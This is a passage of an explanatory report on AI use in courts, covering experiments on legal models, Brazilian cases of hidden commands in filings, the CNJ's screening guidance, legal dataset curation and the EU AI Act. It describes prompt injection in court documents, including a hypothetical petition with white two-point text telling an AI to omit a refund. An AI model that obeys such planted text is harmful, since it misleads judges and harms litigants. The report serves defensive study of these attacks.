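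The note is fairly clearly the cause, at least for Qwen3-8B, because the two versions of each case were otherwise identical. The Chinese tests with misleading statutes and opinions used the same kind of comparison.

### Citing the right law for the wrong reason

The main experiment by Sadhu and colleagues suggests that a judge who read the legal reasoning in a manipulated draft would often fail to notice the manipulation. The experiment was a kind of counterfactual audit in which the researchers changed the law and kept the facts the same. For example, they asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, instead of Article 8.

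The models usually named the article they had been asked about. But when the article changed, the verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases among the six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, was 40%.

Some of those unchanged verdicts were correct, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore repeated the test on cases in which the European Court had found a violation of exactly one of the two. A model that applied the law correctly would change its verdict every time. The five models tested did so in 21% to 53% of cases.

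Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the real article with a placeholder that had no legal standing, and the two Qwen models changed their verdicts more often than they had for the other real article. Some changes that look like sensitivity to the law may therefore be reactions to any unfamiliar wording. The researchers accept that their design does not fully separate the two.

They also tested American precedents by replacing the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and asking models to choose the right holding from a list of five. The choice changed at most 22% of the time. This result is less worrying, because the rest of the passage may have contained enough information for the models to choose correctly without the name.

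Training on legal reasoning did not solve the problem either. The researchers reconstructed a legal model, Legal-Δ-14B, as closely as they could from its published parts, and the reconstruction depended no more on the named law than the general models did.

When a judge reviews an AI draft, a correct citation and fluent reasons are therefore weak evidence that the cited law produced the verdict. A hidden command could have produced it, and the reasons might look much the same. This is an inference, because Sadhu and colleagues did not test whether people can tell such drafts apart.

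### Stronger models and repeated attempts

The five models in the injection test were small, and the most capable models appear to be harder to manipulate. Researchers at the Wharton School ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded work, and most frontier models resisted hidden instructions. Grading differs from judging a case, but both require a model to evaluate a document written by someone who wants a favourable result.

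Which result is more relevant depends on the model a court or law firm uses. LexIA, the AI system of the state court in Mato Grosso, can switch between Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and other models, according to Sagin. The Wharton result is more relevant to that kind of system. The results for Qwen and Llama are more relevant to an office that runs a small open model on its own computers to keep client files private. Sagin warns against relying on either kind of model, noting that newer ones resist simple commands better but none is immune.

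Even a low success rate could make hiding instructions in filings worthwhile for someone who expects no punishment. Suppose a firm puts a hidden command in its standard template, files 500 petitions a year, and the command works in one petition out of 50. The firm would influence ten cases a year with almost no effort. It could be fined only if someone found the text, but a single discovery could lead the courts to check its other filings.

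The filings that courts have already found would make a better test than artificial cases. The Superior Court of Justice could run each of the 40 or more filings it has found through its own tools several times, with and without the hidden text, and compare the summaries. That would show whether hidden commands in real filings affect the systems that Brazilian judges use, which neither the fines nor the experiments have established.

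## Brazil's national guidance on screening documents for court AI

On June 9, 2026, four weeks after the fine in Parauapebas, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) unanimously approved guidance for courts on hidden commands. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) advises courts to treat everything in a case file as untrusted data, including attachments, metadata and text that software reads from images. Courts should screen this material before a model receives it, because checking the finished answer may not reveal that a hidden command shaped it.

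### Binding rules and advice

The technical note is based on CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which sets the binding rules on AI in Brazil's courts. The resolution created a national committee on AI in the judiciary and lets the full council ratify the committee's statements. The committee issued a statement on prompt injection on May 27, and the council adopted it as the technical note.

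The note contains only proposals and recommendations. CNJ forwarded it to a regional labour court for information and "possible measures", according to the covering message. Rodrigo Badaró, the council member who presented the case for approval, preferred to develop standards gradually because the technology and the threats are still changing, according to CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026). He left room for binding rules later. The council also feared that introducing everything at once would strain budgets and lead courts to comply only on paper.

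| Subject | Resolution 615 requires | The note recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Courts list every AI system on a national platform, Sinapses | Add details of each system's exposure to hostile text |
| Audits | The committee sets an audit protocol, and high-risk systems undergo regular audits | Test systems with hostile documents |
| Incidents | Courts report harmful incidents to the committee within 72 hours | Keep the suspicious passage, the logs and the model's version |
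| Human review | Judges check AI output and remain fully responsible for decisions | Give reviewers training, sources and warnings |
| Openness | Courts log AI use internally, but judges choose whether to mention it in a decision | Record any hidden command in the case file |

The resolution's original annex classes a tool that summarises documents as low risk if a person supervises it, and a tool that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts as high risk. Summary tools are therefore exempt from the regular audits that high-risk systems need, although courts must still review them periodically. The note recommends, but does not require, that summary tools reading outside documents be among the first systems protected. This is a better judgment of the risk from hidden commands than the annex's classification.

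Resolution 615 also requires that data used to develop court systems represent the variety of cases courts handle. A court must withdraw a system if it cannot remove a discriminatory bias. Courts must also keep a copy of the dataset behind each important version of a model, normally until at least a year after replacing that version. These copies could help investigators trace a biased answer to its source, but they would help much less with a commercial model, because the court does not hold its training data.

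### One petition with white text

In a hypothetical case, a customer sues a phone company for R$10,000 over wrongful charges, in a court that uses a model to summarise petitions for the judge. On page 6 of the petition, the customer states that the company has already refunded R$2,000. Page 9 contains an instruction, in white two-point type, for any AI to leave out the refund and describe the debt as undisputed.

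The process that CNJ recommends starts with extracting the text. Plain text would not show that the line on page 9 was white, so CNJ wants courts to keep the size and colour of the type, its contrast with the background, its position and its layer in the file, along with the document and page it came from. The software can then separate what a person would normally see from what is merely present in the file:

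| Passage | Page | Appearance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company refunded R$2,000 | 6 | 12-point, black on white | Visible text, sent to the model |
| Leave out the refund | 9 | 2-point, white on white | Suspicious text, kept apart |
| Footnote on the interest rate | 4 | 7-point, pale grey on white | Depends on the court's threshold |

The CNJ lists tiny type and low contrast as warning signs but sets no thresholds for either. A strict threshold would set aside legitimate footnotes, while a loose one would let an attacker avoid detection by using a slightly darker grey. The CNJ also lists hidden layers, but many scanned documents contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. A screening tool would have to compare that layer with the words visible in the scan to avoid flagging many ordinary exhibits.

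The software then logs the suspicious passage, the page and the technical reason for setting it apart. It sends the model only the visible text, marked as material to analyse. The marking helps, but a model may still follow a command inside the marked text.

CNJ would prefer a separate system to do all this before the AI tool receives anything. That way, a model that followed a hidden command could not alter the log. Several tools could also share the cleaned text, which CNJ suggests could be kept in the judiciary's central data store.

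The model must then answer in fixed fields, which CNJ calls a response contract. For a summary, these might be the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with page references. In this case, the refund should appear under the main facts with a reference to page 6.

Before anyone reads the summary, a filter outside the model checks it against fixed rules. It looks for passwords, confidential data and the court's internal instructions. It also looks for the language of a ruling, such as "julgo procedente" (roughly, "I find for the claimant"), which a summary tool should not produce. If the filter finds such a phrase, it can block the summary or raise an alert that sends it to a person. The rule would need an exception for quotations, since an accurate summary of an appeal may quote the ruling under appeal.

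Finally, a person reviews the summary, along with the page references and a warning about page 9. The court then records in the case file the type of hidden text found, what the system did with it and when. CNJ leaves any punishment to the judge.

### Why courts should keep the hidden text

The CNJ advises against silently deleting passages such as the line on page 9, because they may matter to an audit, an investigation or the case itself. Deleting the line would protect the model just as well as setting it aside, but judges could hardly have fined the lawyers in the Brazilian cases if software had silently removed the evidence.

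There are two further reasons to keep it. First, the phone company's lawyer may give the original petition to a chatbot, and the note in the case file would warn the lawyer about page 9. Second, if the software sets aside the harmless footnote by mistake, the customer can see the error and object. Silently deleting the footnote would remove part of the customer's case and undermine the right to be heard.

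CNJ wants courts to keep several records after an incident: the model's version and settings, the court's instructions to it, the input and output, and a hash of the relevant passages (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). Technical staff can then check whether a hidden command worked by running the same request with and without it, as in the test suggested earlier for the Superior Court of Justice's filings.

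### A summary can be accurate and still steered

CNJ calls output filtering necessary but insufficient. Some attacks try to extract secrets, such as a password or a sealed document, which a court can define in advance and a program can search for. But other attacks try to change the model's behaviour, and the resulting output may contain nothing forbidden.

A fair summary would read, "The customer claims R$10,000 for wrongful charges (page 2). The company has refunded R$2,000 (page 6)." If the screening fails and the model follows the instruction on page 9, the summary contains only the first sentence. It still passes every fixed rule because it is accurate, neutral in tone and correctly referenced.

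Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) expects page references to help reviewers notice omissions as well as unsupported claims. The references are much more useful for finding unsupported claims, because a missing fact has no reference to check. A program could list every sum of money in a petition and flag any that the summary leaves out. That would catch the omission of a refund amount, but not of a legal argument.

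When screening catches the command, it avoids this problem because the model never receives it. But screening only catches commands that look unusual. An attacker could write the same instruction in ordinary black type on page 70 of an attachment, where few people would read it. The petition could also mislead the model without any command, as visible opinions did in the Chinese tests described earlier. Screening for white text would not remove such opinions, and it shouldn't, since parties are entitled to argue their case.

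### Audits, the register and search collections

The proposed audits would test both the model and the software that prepares documents for it. Testers would use petitions, images and search collections containing white text, tiny type, hostile metadata, comments, overlapping objects, active links and words placed outside the visible page. They would also use images designed to cause text-recognition errors. The audits should check whether the system separates suspicious text and records the source of each passage, and whether the model resists commands planted in the test material.

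CNJ warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a tool catches all 30 hidden commands in a test. A tool that misses 9.5% of such commands would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.905^30 ≈ 0.05

Despite its perfect score, the tool could therefore still miss nearly one in ten commands like those in the test. The score is even weaker evidence of how the tool would handle new methods of hiding text, so CNJ recommends varied, recurring tests adapted to the system. The note does not set a pass mark.

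Courts already have to register their AI systems in Sinapses. CNJ proposes adding at least 15 fields on exposure to attack, which would help show which systems need testing first. The fields would record, among other things, whether a system reads outside documents, uses retrieval, handles confidential data, separates suspicious text, and has undergone adversarial testing. CNJ chose Sinapses over a separate survey because courts could keep the entries up to date.

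The register may be less complete for tools that judges obtain themselves. If a court offers no suitable AI system, Resolution 615 allows a judge to subscribe to a commercial one, subject to training and limits on confidential and high-risk uses. The judge must tell the court about it. But a judge who uploads the phone company case to a private chatbot would bypass the court's screening software. This may be the scheme's largest practical gap, because summarizing a case counts as low risk and is therefore permitted.

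For retrieval systems, CNJ recommends checking the quality, provenance and integrity of the search collection and whether it is up to date. It also recommends that courts guard against planted documents and prevent the system from retrieving unvalidated material. The note does not specify how, so courts would have to choose among methods such as those in the poisoning experiments. Screening petitions on arrival would also help. If a court added the customer's petition to a searchable archive without removing the white text, a search on another case could retrieve the command.

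CNJ groups the safeguards into three levels so that courts can introduce them gradually. The first level includes logs, human supervision, basic output checks and a declaration that the system reads outside documents. The second adds secure extraction, separation of suspicious text and fixed answer fields, and the third adds hostile tests and validated search collections. A court could complete the first level and still pass white text to its model. The order makes sense for administrators because logs are cheaper than new extraction software, but it delays the step that would have kept the line on page 9 from reaching the model.

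### What courts have done since

Some courts had begun addressing the problem before the council did. In November 2025, six months before the Parauapebas ruling, Rondônia's state court published a technical note on hidden commands in documents (TJRO, 2025). In July 2026, Acre's court intelligence centre was considering adopting a note by its counterpart in Minas Gerais that treats prompt injection as a form of bad-faith litigation (CIJAC, *Nota Técnica 24/2026*, 2026).

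The response of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) is the best documented. Its technology committee discussed hidden commands on May 13 and stressed the need for rules on outside AI tools. STJ was already drafting those rules. On June 3, the committee heard a preliminary analysis of how to detect prompt injection, according to STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026). By August 12, the committee had taken note of CNJ's recommendations, and STJ was using newly bought AI machines to analyse prompt injection, among other tasks. The minutes do not record a decision to adopt the recommended steps.

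The court's count rose from at least 11 affected cases in early June (Ferraz, 2026, *Prompt injection no TJMG*) to at least 40 filings in Bonin's November report. More people may have been hiding commands, or the court may have become better at finding them or searched more of its files.

The Parauapebas case is still the best evidence of a tool detecting a hidden command. Badaró cites the regional labour court's announcement that Galileu detected the hidden text, issued an alert and blocked the suspicious content, and that the judge then checked it. This supports the accounts that credit the software with the discovery. But the court was describing its own tool, and the case involved a single crude command in capital letters.

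No Brazilian court appears to have published a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The number of hidden commands a tool found cannot show how well it works without the number it missed. A court could measure both rates by mixing a few hundred test petitions, some with hidden text and some without, into copies of real files.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, describe current detection as insufficient and treat a failure to detect a hidden command as a violation of Resolution 615. That would be a demanding standard, since no known tool catches every attack. The resolution requires courts to keep their AI systems secure but does not set a detection rate. It would be much easier to fault a court for not checking for hidden text at all than for missing a well-disguised command.

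Other bodies place more trust in the judge. The court intelligence centre in Minas Gerais, CIJMG (2026), calls the judge's own conduct when using AI the most effective barrier to manipulation. Similarly, the UK judiciary's AI guidance of October 2025 warns judges about white text and stresses that they are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It is a short guide for individual judges and does not set out a technical process for screening documents.

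CNJ also considers human review essential but warns that it can become a formality, especially in busy courts. Reviewers need to know which sources the model used, which passages looked suspicious and what the tool was supposed to produce. This position is more convincing because even a careful judge could find the missing refund only by reading the petition.

Caseloads make such reading less likely. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he agreed to move to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI on its "absurd" volume of work. He said his team always checks everything, which he described as far from blind delegation. If so, the team is following the rules, but it would still miss the refund if it only checked the summary's statements against the cited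 pages.

Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, argue that the resolution still does not control decisive stages of judging. In the phone company case, for example, the judge formally makes the decision, but the summary may determine whether the judge learns about the refund.

The parties could act as a further check if they knew that a model had summarised their filings. The phone company would quickly notice that its refund was missing. But even after amendments in 2026, the resolution lets judges decide whether to mention that AI helped draft a ruling, according to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026). Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). Showing the summary to both sides before the judge relies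 on it would let them correct omissions, whether or not a hidden command caused them.

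## Legal datasets built by selection and filtering

Dataset builders can influence what a model learns through curation (choosing and documenting sources) and filtering (removing or setting apart unwanted text). Screening petitions can keep hidden commands away from a court's model, but it cannot change what the model learned in training. Two large open collections of legal text use different criteria. Pile of Law (2022) based its filtering rules on how courts handle private and offensive material, while the KL3M Data Project (2025) starts with whether developers may lawfully use a document.

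### What courts keep out of the public record

Henderson and colleagues (2022) built *Pile of Law*, a 256-gigabyte dataset of English-language text that includes court opinions, contracts, agency rules and legislative records. They objected that developers filtered harmful text with ad hoc methods that ignored context. They looked to the law for better rules because courts have long had to decide what a public record may contain.

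US federal courts have fairly exact rules for private information. People who file documents must give only the last four digits of a social security or bank account number, only the year of a birth date and only a child's initials. Judges sometimes use pseudonyms for people whom publicity could endanger. A dataset builder can copy these rules, for example by shortening an account number and leaving the rest of the document intact. Henderson and colleagues proposed that filters could learn such rules from court records.

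The names a filter removes depend on which courts' judgments it learned from. American courts usually name adult parties, whereas the Czech decisions collected for *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) came from official databases that the courts had anonymised. A filter that learned from American judgments would therefore keep many names that a Czech court would remove.

Filtering offensive language requires even more context. In a discrimination case, a slur may be the main evidence, so removing it could make the judgment incomprehensible. An automatic filter that is triggered by words about race, whatever the court decided, could also treat opposite rulings alike. *Loving v. Virginia* struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, while *Dred Scott v. Sandford* held in 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens. Both opinions discuss race at length, so a cutoff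 strict enough to remove *Dred Scott* might also remove *Loving*.

### KL3M's three tests

*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) aims to avoid text that could expose developers to claims for copyright infringement or breach of contract. It applies up to three tests to each source and accepts the source if it passes one.

The first test is whether the text was free of copyright from the start, as statutes, judicial decisions and most works of the US government are. The second is whether it has since entered the public domain, for instance because the copyright expired. If it meets neither test, the last is whether a licence grants broad enough rights, including commercial use. Wikipedia fails because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, which the researchers believe would bind any model trained on it.

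None of these tests checks whether a document is accurate, current or fair. They can favour outdated text, since old works are more likely to be out of copyright. KL3M includes the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* instead of a recent one. Bommarito and colleagues argue that its definitions have been stable for centuries. Many have, but the book predates the Nineteenth Amendment, which guaranteed women the vote in 1920, and *Loving v. Virginia*, which struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967.

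The collection held 132.3 million documents in April 2025, or about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its makers estimated the token counts from a sample of about 58 million documents:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings with the US securities regulator | 975.3 | 72.3% |
| US federal court filings and dockets | 78.6 | 5.8% |
| EU Official Journal | 52.4 | 3.9% |
| US court opinions | 16.7 | 1.2% |
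| UK legislation | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| United States Code | 0.07 | 0.005% |
| Other US government material, including patents | 223.2 | 16.6% |

Training a model on KL3M as it stands would use about 58 times as much text from company filings as from court opinions. The court filings also need care, because lawyers write many of them to persuade and invented citations usually enter the record through them. Private lawyers' briefs are not government works, so the legal basis for including them looks weaker than for judgments.

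Pile of Law is at least ten times smaller, according to Bommarito and colleagues. They also point out that its licence bars commercial use and that it does not provide the original documents.

### A record for every document

KL3M's main strength is provenance. For each document, it stores the original file, the source address, the legal status and a hash. The final training data links back to the extracted text, which links back to the original file. For example, the entry for a 1951 handbook for loggers lists its title, creator, publication date and library catalogue numbers.

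If someone found an invented case in one of the filings, a developer could trace the passage to its source and leave it out of the next dataset, though this would not change a model already trained on it. Stored copies also protect against attackers who buy lapsed web addresses and replace their contents, one of the poisoning methods described earlier. But the hash shows only that a file has not changed since KL3M collected it, so a document that was false when collected would still pass the check.

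The standard fields record a document's licence but not whether the law in it is still in force. Bommarito and colleagues list keeping up with legal change as future work.

### What each step can fix

Curation usually involves several steps, each with its own blind spot:

| Step | Fault it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Planted pages and unreliable commentary | Slant in genuine judgments |
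| Extracting text | Misread words and lost headings | Errors in the original document |
| Removing duplicates | Extra weight for text copied many times | A false statement that appears once |
| Filtering | Garbled, private or offensive text | False law in fluent prose |
| Recording dates and jurisdictions | Old or foreign rules that look current and local | Errors by a model that ignores the record |
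| Publishing documentation | Gaps that users would not notice | The gaps themselves |

The developers of a family of Chinese legal models, described in *LegalOne* (2026), removed near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. It quickly estimates how many short phrases two documents share:

overlap = phrases in both documents ÷ phrases in either document

Removing near-duplicate documents can go wrong with statutes. Suppose a state cuts its deposit limit from three months' rent to two by changing one word in the middle of a 200-word section. Each version contains 196 five-word phrases. The two versions share 191 of the 201 distinct phrases between them, an overlap of 95%. A program that deletes one document from every pair with an overlap above 80% might keep the old limit and discard the new one. To reliably keep the new one, it would have to compare the versions' effective dates.

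The LegalOne team also used a small general model to calculate each document's perplexity, and removed documents that scored above 30:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Perplexity filtering scores a text using the probability a language model gives to each token, and removes texts that score too high. A score of 30 means that the next token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely ones. The filter removes garbled scans, but it might also remove archaic judgments or testimony in dialect. It would keep a well-written page about a repealed statute. KL3M's quality scores have a similar weakness, because they measure features such as punctuation, line length and repetition.

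Deduplication and filtering cut the Turkish collection in *Mecellem Models* (2026), a mixture of legal and general web text, from 132.6 million documents to 72.2 million. The reduction indicates how strict the process was, but not whether it improved a model's legal answers.

Good documentation shows what a dataset is missing. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) lists the period covered for each court. Coverage of the Supreme Court of Canada goes back to 1877, but coverage of the Ontario Court of Appeal starts only in 2007. A developer can then warn users that a model trained on this collection may have little information about Ontario appeals decided before 2007.

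### Judgments that are wrong but still part of the law

*Dred Scott* and the old California deposit limit pose a similar problem for dataset builders because neither is current law, yet lawyers sometimes need to know both.

Deleting superseded law is the simplest option, but it can remove material a model needs. A model that had never read *Dred Scott* would struggle to explain why the Fourteenth Amendment defines citizenship, and it would still learn about the case in fragments from later opinions that quote it. An old version of a statute may even decide a live dispute. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version that applies generally depends on when the relevant events took place, although there are exceptions. A dispute about a deposit paid in 2023 may therefore require the old three-month limit.

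**Labelling** keeps the text and adds a warning about its status. For statutes, the label should include the dates each version took effect and lapsed. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether models can correctly give these dates and identify the version in force on a given day.

A label in a separate database field does not help if the model is trained only on the text. A label at the top of the document may not be enough either, because developers often split long opinions into pieces. A warning at the start of *Dred Scott* would be missing from most of the pieces. The developer would have to repeat it in each one and update it when the law changed. Quotations in other cases would need labels too, since an unflagged opinion describing *Casey* led to an error by Lexis+ AI.

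Reliable labels for how later cases treat earlier ones are scarce. The 236 pairs of cases that Zhang and colleagues used came from an official list that includes a decision only if a Supreme Court majority expressly overruled it. The list therefore leaves out cases that later courts only limited or discredited, as well as *Dred Scott*, which constitutional amendments superseded. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) uses finer labels but covers only 239 citations, whereas KL3M contains 6.9 million court opinions. Models could label the rest, but their errors on overruled cases suggest that people would need to check the results.

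**Reweighting** makes some documents count for more in training than others. Suppose 900 documents give the old deposit limit and 100 give the new one. To make the new limit 90% of the total, the developer would have to count each new document 81 times or keep only about 11 of the old ones. Counting documents that many times encourages memorisation, and keeping so few of the old ones is close to deletion. Neither method adds information about which limit applies in which year.

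Labelling therefore seems the best choice for outdated rules, although nobody appears to have compared the three methods on the same legal model. Labelling works less well for discrimination. If a court gave one ethnic group longer sentences for decades, each judgment might look lawful by itself and the pattern would appear only in the whole collection, so nobody could attach a warning to a particular judgment with much confidence.

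### Looking for slant in Swiss judgments

Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2025), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, looked for bias in an open dataset of 85,274 cases in German, French and Italian. They took English terms that experts had marked as ones to avoid when referring to groups of people, translated them and added related forms. Then they counted how often each word appeared in cases that the court dismissed.

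About 76% of the training cases ended in dismissal. If the French word "victime" (victim) were unrelated to the outcome, 2,993 of its 3,928 appearances should have been in dismissed cases. The actual number was 3,132, a small difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. By contrast, 44% of the 144 appearances of the German word "Hausfrau" (housewife) were in successful cases, compared with 24% of cases overall.

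These links can be observed directly in the data, without inferring them from a model's answers, but they do not prove prejudice. The Italian word for housewife, "casalinga", was associated with dismissal, while the French and German words for "Arab" or "Arabic" were associated with opposite outcomes. Differences in the kinds of case could explain these patterns. Chance could too, because the researchers tested many words and accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. They also split long cases into pieces and counted each piece separately, although pieces of the same case share an outcome. Deleting every case that contains a suspicious word would remove a good deal of ordinary law from the dataset.

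Wehnert and colleagues also gave the rarer successful cases more weight when they trained models to predict outcomes. Three versions that differed only in their random starting point predicted 70%, 78% and 80% of the test cases correctly. Always predicting dismissal would have been right 81% of the time. The least accurate version identified 72% of the successful cases, more than either of the others. The researchers do not give scores for the same models without reweighting, so its effect is unclear.

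### What legal training text has changed

It is easier to measure the benefit of adding legal text than the benefit of curating it. Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, took ModernBERT, a model that classifies and searches text but does not write answers, and trained it further on 8.3 million US court opinions. The scores are averages over five runs:

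| Task | Original model | After legal training |
|---|---|---|
| Sort Supreme Court opinions by subject | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| Choose a cited case's holding | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Find the cited passage (top ten results) | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Find the rule for a bar exam question (top ten results) | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The gains are modest but statistically significant, and the added opinions are the most likely cause because the researchers compared the same model before and after. A larger version improved on American legal terms but got worse on terms from the European Court of Human Rights, which is fairly direct evidence that a one-sided legal collection can narrow a model's legal knowledge. The researchers did not test for social bias.

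Stammbach and Henderson also ran one small test of cleaning. They trained one model on 5% of the original opinions and another on 5% of a cleaned version. The model trained on the original text did slightly better at sorting Supreme Court opinions. They could not find enough detail about the cleaning to explain the result, which is an argument for better documentation. One task is not enough to conclude that cleaning does harm.

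Training on more legal text can also make a model overconfident. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that extra legal training made two Qwen3 models more accurate when they had all the evidence or had to rely on memory, but worse when part of the evidence was missing and they should have declined to answer. A tenant who leaves out a key fact might therefore get a more confident wrong answer from the specialised model.

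Training on legal text alone may not give the best results, either. *LegalMidm* (2026) reports Korean experiments in which a mix of general and legal text gave better results on most legal tasks than legal text alone. The LegalOne team used four parts general text to six parts legal text. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), from Brazil, calls legal data essential to the model's performance on legal tasks. But the developers also filtered, scored and rewrote documents, so the final result cannot show how much each step helped.

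Outside law, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on web text with different amounts of filtering and found training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. This is reassuring about clumsy or repetitive writing, but less so about false statements of law, which can be well written.

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of curation on models' legal answers. That would require training otherwise identical models on curated and uncurated versions of the same collection, then testing both for accuracy and bias. The ModernBERT comparison comes closest, but it covered only one cleaning method and one task.

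### Law that the collections miss

Most gaps in legal datasets arise before any filtering. For example, many disputes end in settlements whose terms stay private. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deposit disputes settle, with the tenant recovering some money in each, while the other 100 go to judgment and tenants win 40. A model trained only on the judgments would learn from data in which tenants win 40% of cases, although 94% of all the tenants got something back. Checking the judgments for errors would not fix this, because the settlements are missing from the data.

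Some decisions, such as a trial judge's oral rulings, never become public text. In the United States, "unpublished" often means only that a decision is not a binding precedent, and many such decisions are online. Dataset builders may still discard the short ones. Stammbach and Henderson left out opinions of fewer than 500 tokens, and *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) dropped those under 2,000 characters as procedural stubs. Such filters make sense for studying legal reasoning, but they remove examples of how courts handle routine business.

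Coverage of state and local law is also weak. KL3M's listed sources include federal statutes but no collection of state statutes, so a model trained only on KL3M could learn about Assembly Bill 12 only from other documents that discuss it. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a collection of American local ordinances, which matter to tenants in cities with their own rent rules.

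Language coverage is also uneven. The Swiss collection has about 50,000 cases in German, 31,000 in French and only 4,000 in Italian. The Czech project added 300,511 decisions, including some from regional administrative courts, and extended its coverage by six years to September 2024.

Licensing creates gaps even in English-language data. KL3M has UK legislation but no collection of UK judgments, and Bommarito and colleagues say that British licences restrict the computational analysis that training involves. A model trained only on KL3M would learn British statutes largely without the decisions that interpret them.

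## The EU AI Act's data duties for systems used by judges

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain AI tools for judges as high-risk. Companies that supply these tools will have to meet detailed requirements, including checking training data and protecting against planted text. The requirements take effect for court tools on December 2, 2027.

### Which legal tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8 includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to "a concrete set of facts". It also covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

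The Act's recital on the administration of justice, which helps courts interpret this category, cites the risk to fair trials. AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital excludes systems used for "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect individual cases.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these principles to particular tools:

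| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments from the case file | Yes | Helps a judge apply law to facts |
| Suggests precedents after analysing a case's facts | Yes | Helps a judge interpret the law |
| Searches case law by keyword | No | Finds sources without interpreting them |
| Anonymises judgments | No | Performs an administrative task |
| Does research for a law firm | No | The firm does not act for the court |
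| Drafts an arbitrator's award | Yes, if the award has legal effects for the parties | Does similar work outside the courts |

A judge's drafting tool is high-risk under the Act, but a law firm's research tool is not, even if both run on the same model. The judge's tool remains high-risk even if a judge checks every draft.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) treat a tool as high-risk if it helps with either legal research or applying the law, although Annex III joins the two with "and". This reading makes sense, since bad research can decide a case. However, the guidelines are not binding, and they state that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

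Suppliers can also claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or for improving work a person has already finished. For example, a tool might compare a judge's completed draft with the case file and list factual questions the draft misses. The supplier itself assesses whether the exemption applies, but must document the assessment and register the system.

### Article 10 and the supplier's data

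Suppose a small company supplies an AI assistant to the tenancy courts of a bilingual EU country. The assistant reads both sides' filings, searches a collection of statutes and judgments, and drafts a decision. The company built it on another developer's general-purpose model, which it fine-tuned on 40,000 tenancy judgments. Only 4,000 of those judgments are in the minority language, although a quarter of the courts' cases are in that language.

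Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the place and setting in which the court will use the system. The supplier must also track where the data came from, how it was prepared and what is missing, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

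Minority-language judgments make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The supplier would need another 8,000 of them to match the caseload, bringing the total to 12,000 out of 48,000. The Act does not require the shares to match, so the supplier could argue that 4,000 judgments are enough if tests show that the assistant works equally well in both languages.

Outdated law is harder to classify. If the country halved its deposit limit in 2025, older judgments would still be correct for their time, but a dataset made up mostly of them would be a poor basis for deciding cases in 2028. Article 10 mentions updating as part of data preparation, and the date labels described earlier would help.

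The supplier must also examine the data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps against them. This duty applies even if nobody has traced a wrong answer to the data. The Act doesn't prescribe a test, but a counterfactual audit could be used to check the result.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Suppose the country's courts used to award tenants from one ethnic group less compensation. To find this pattern in the judgments, the supplier may need to know the tenants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally prohibits it from processing.

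Article 4a of the Act exceptionally permits a supplier to use sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The supplier must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must then secure the sensitive data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected, if not sooner.

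The permission will often be unnecessary for a counterfactual audit, because testers can insert an invented ethnicity into a file. It matters more for studying past judgments, where the parties' real ethnicity may reveal a pattern, but the ban on sharing could prevent a court from giving its records to the supplier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a court could do the analysis itself, though Article 4a does not require it to.

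### Accuracy, feedback and attacks

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The supplier must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. Tests on published judgments could overstate accuracy because the general model may have been trained on them. The supplier cannot rule out this test leakage without seeing the model's training data.

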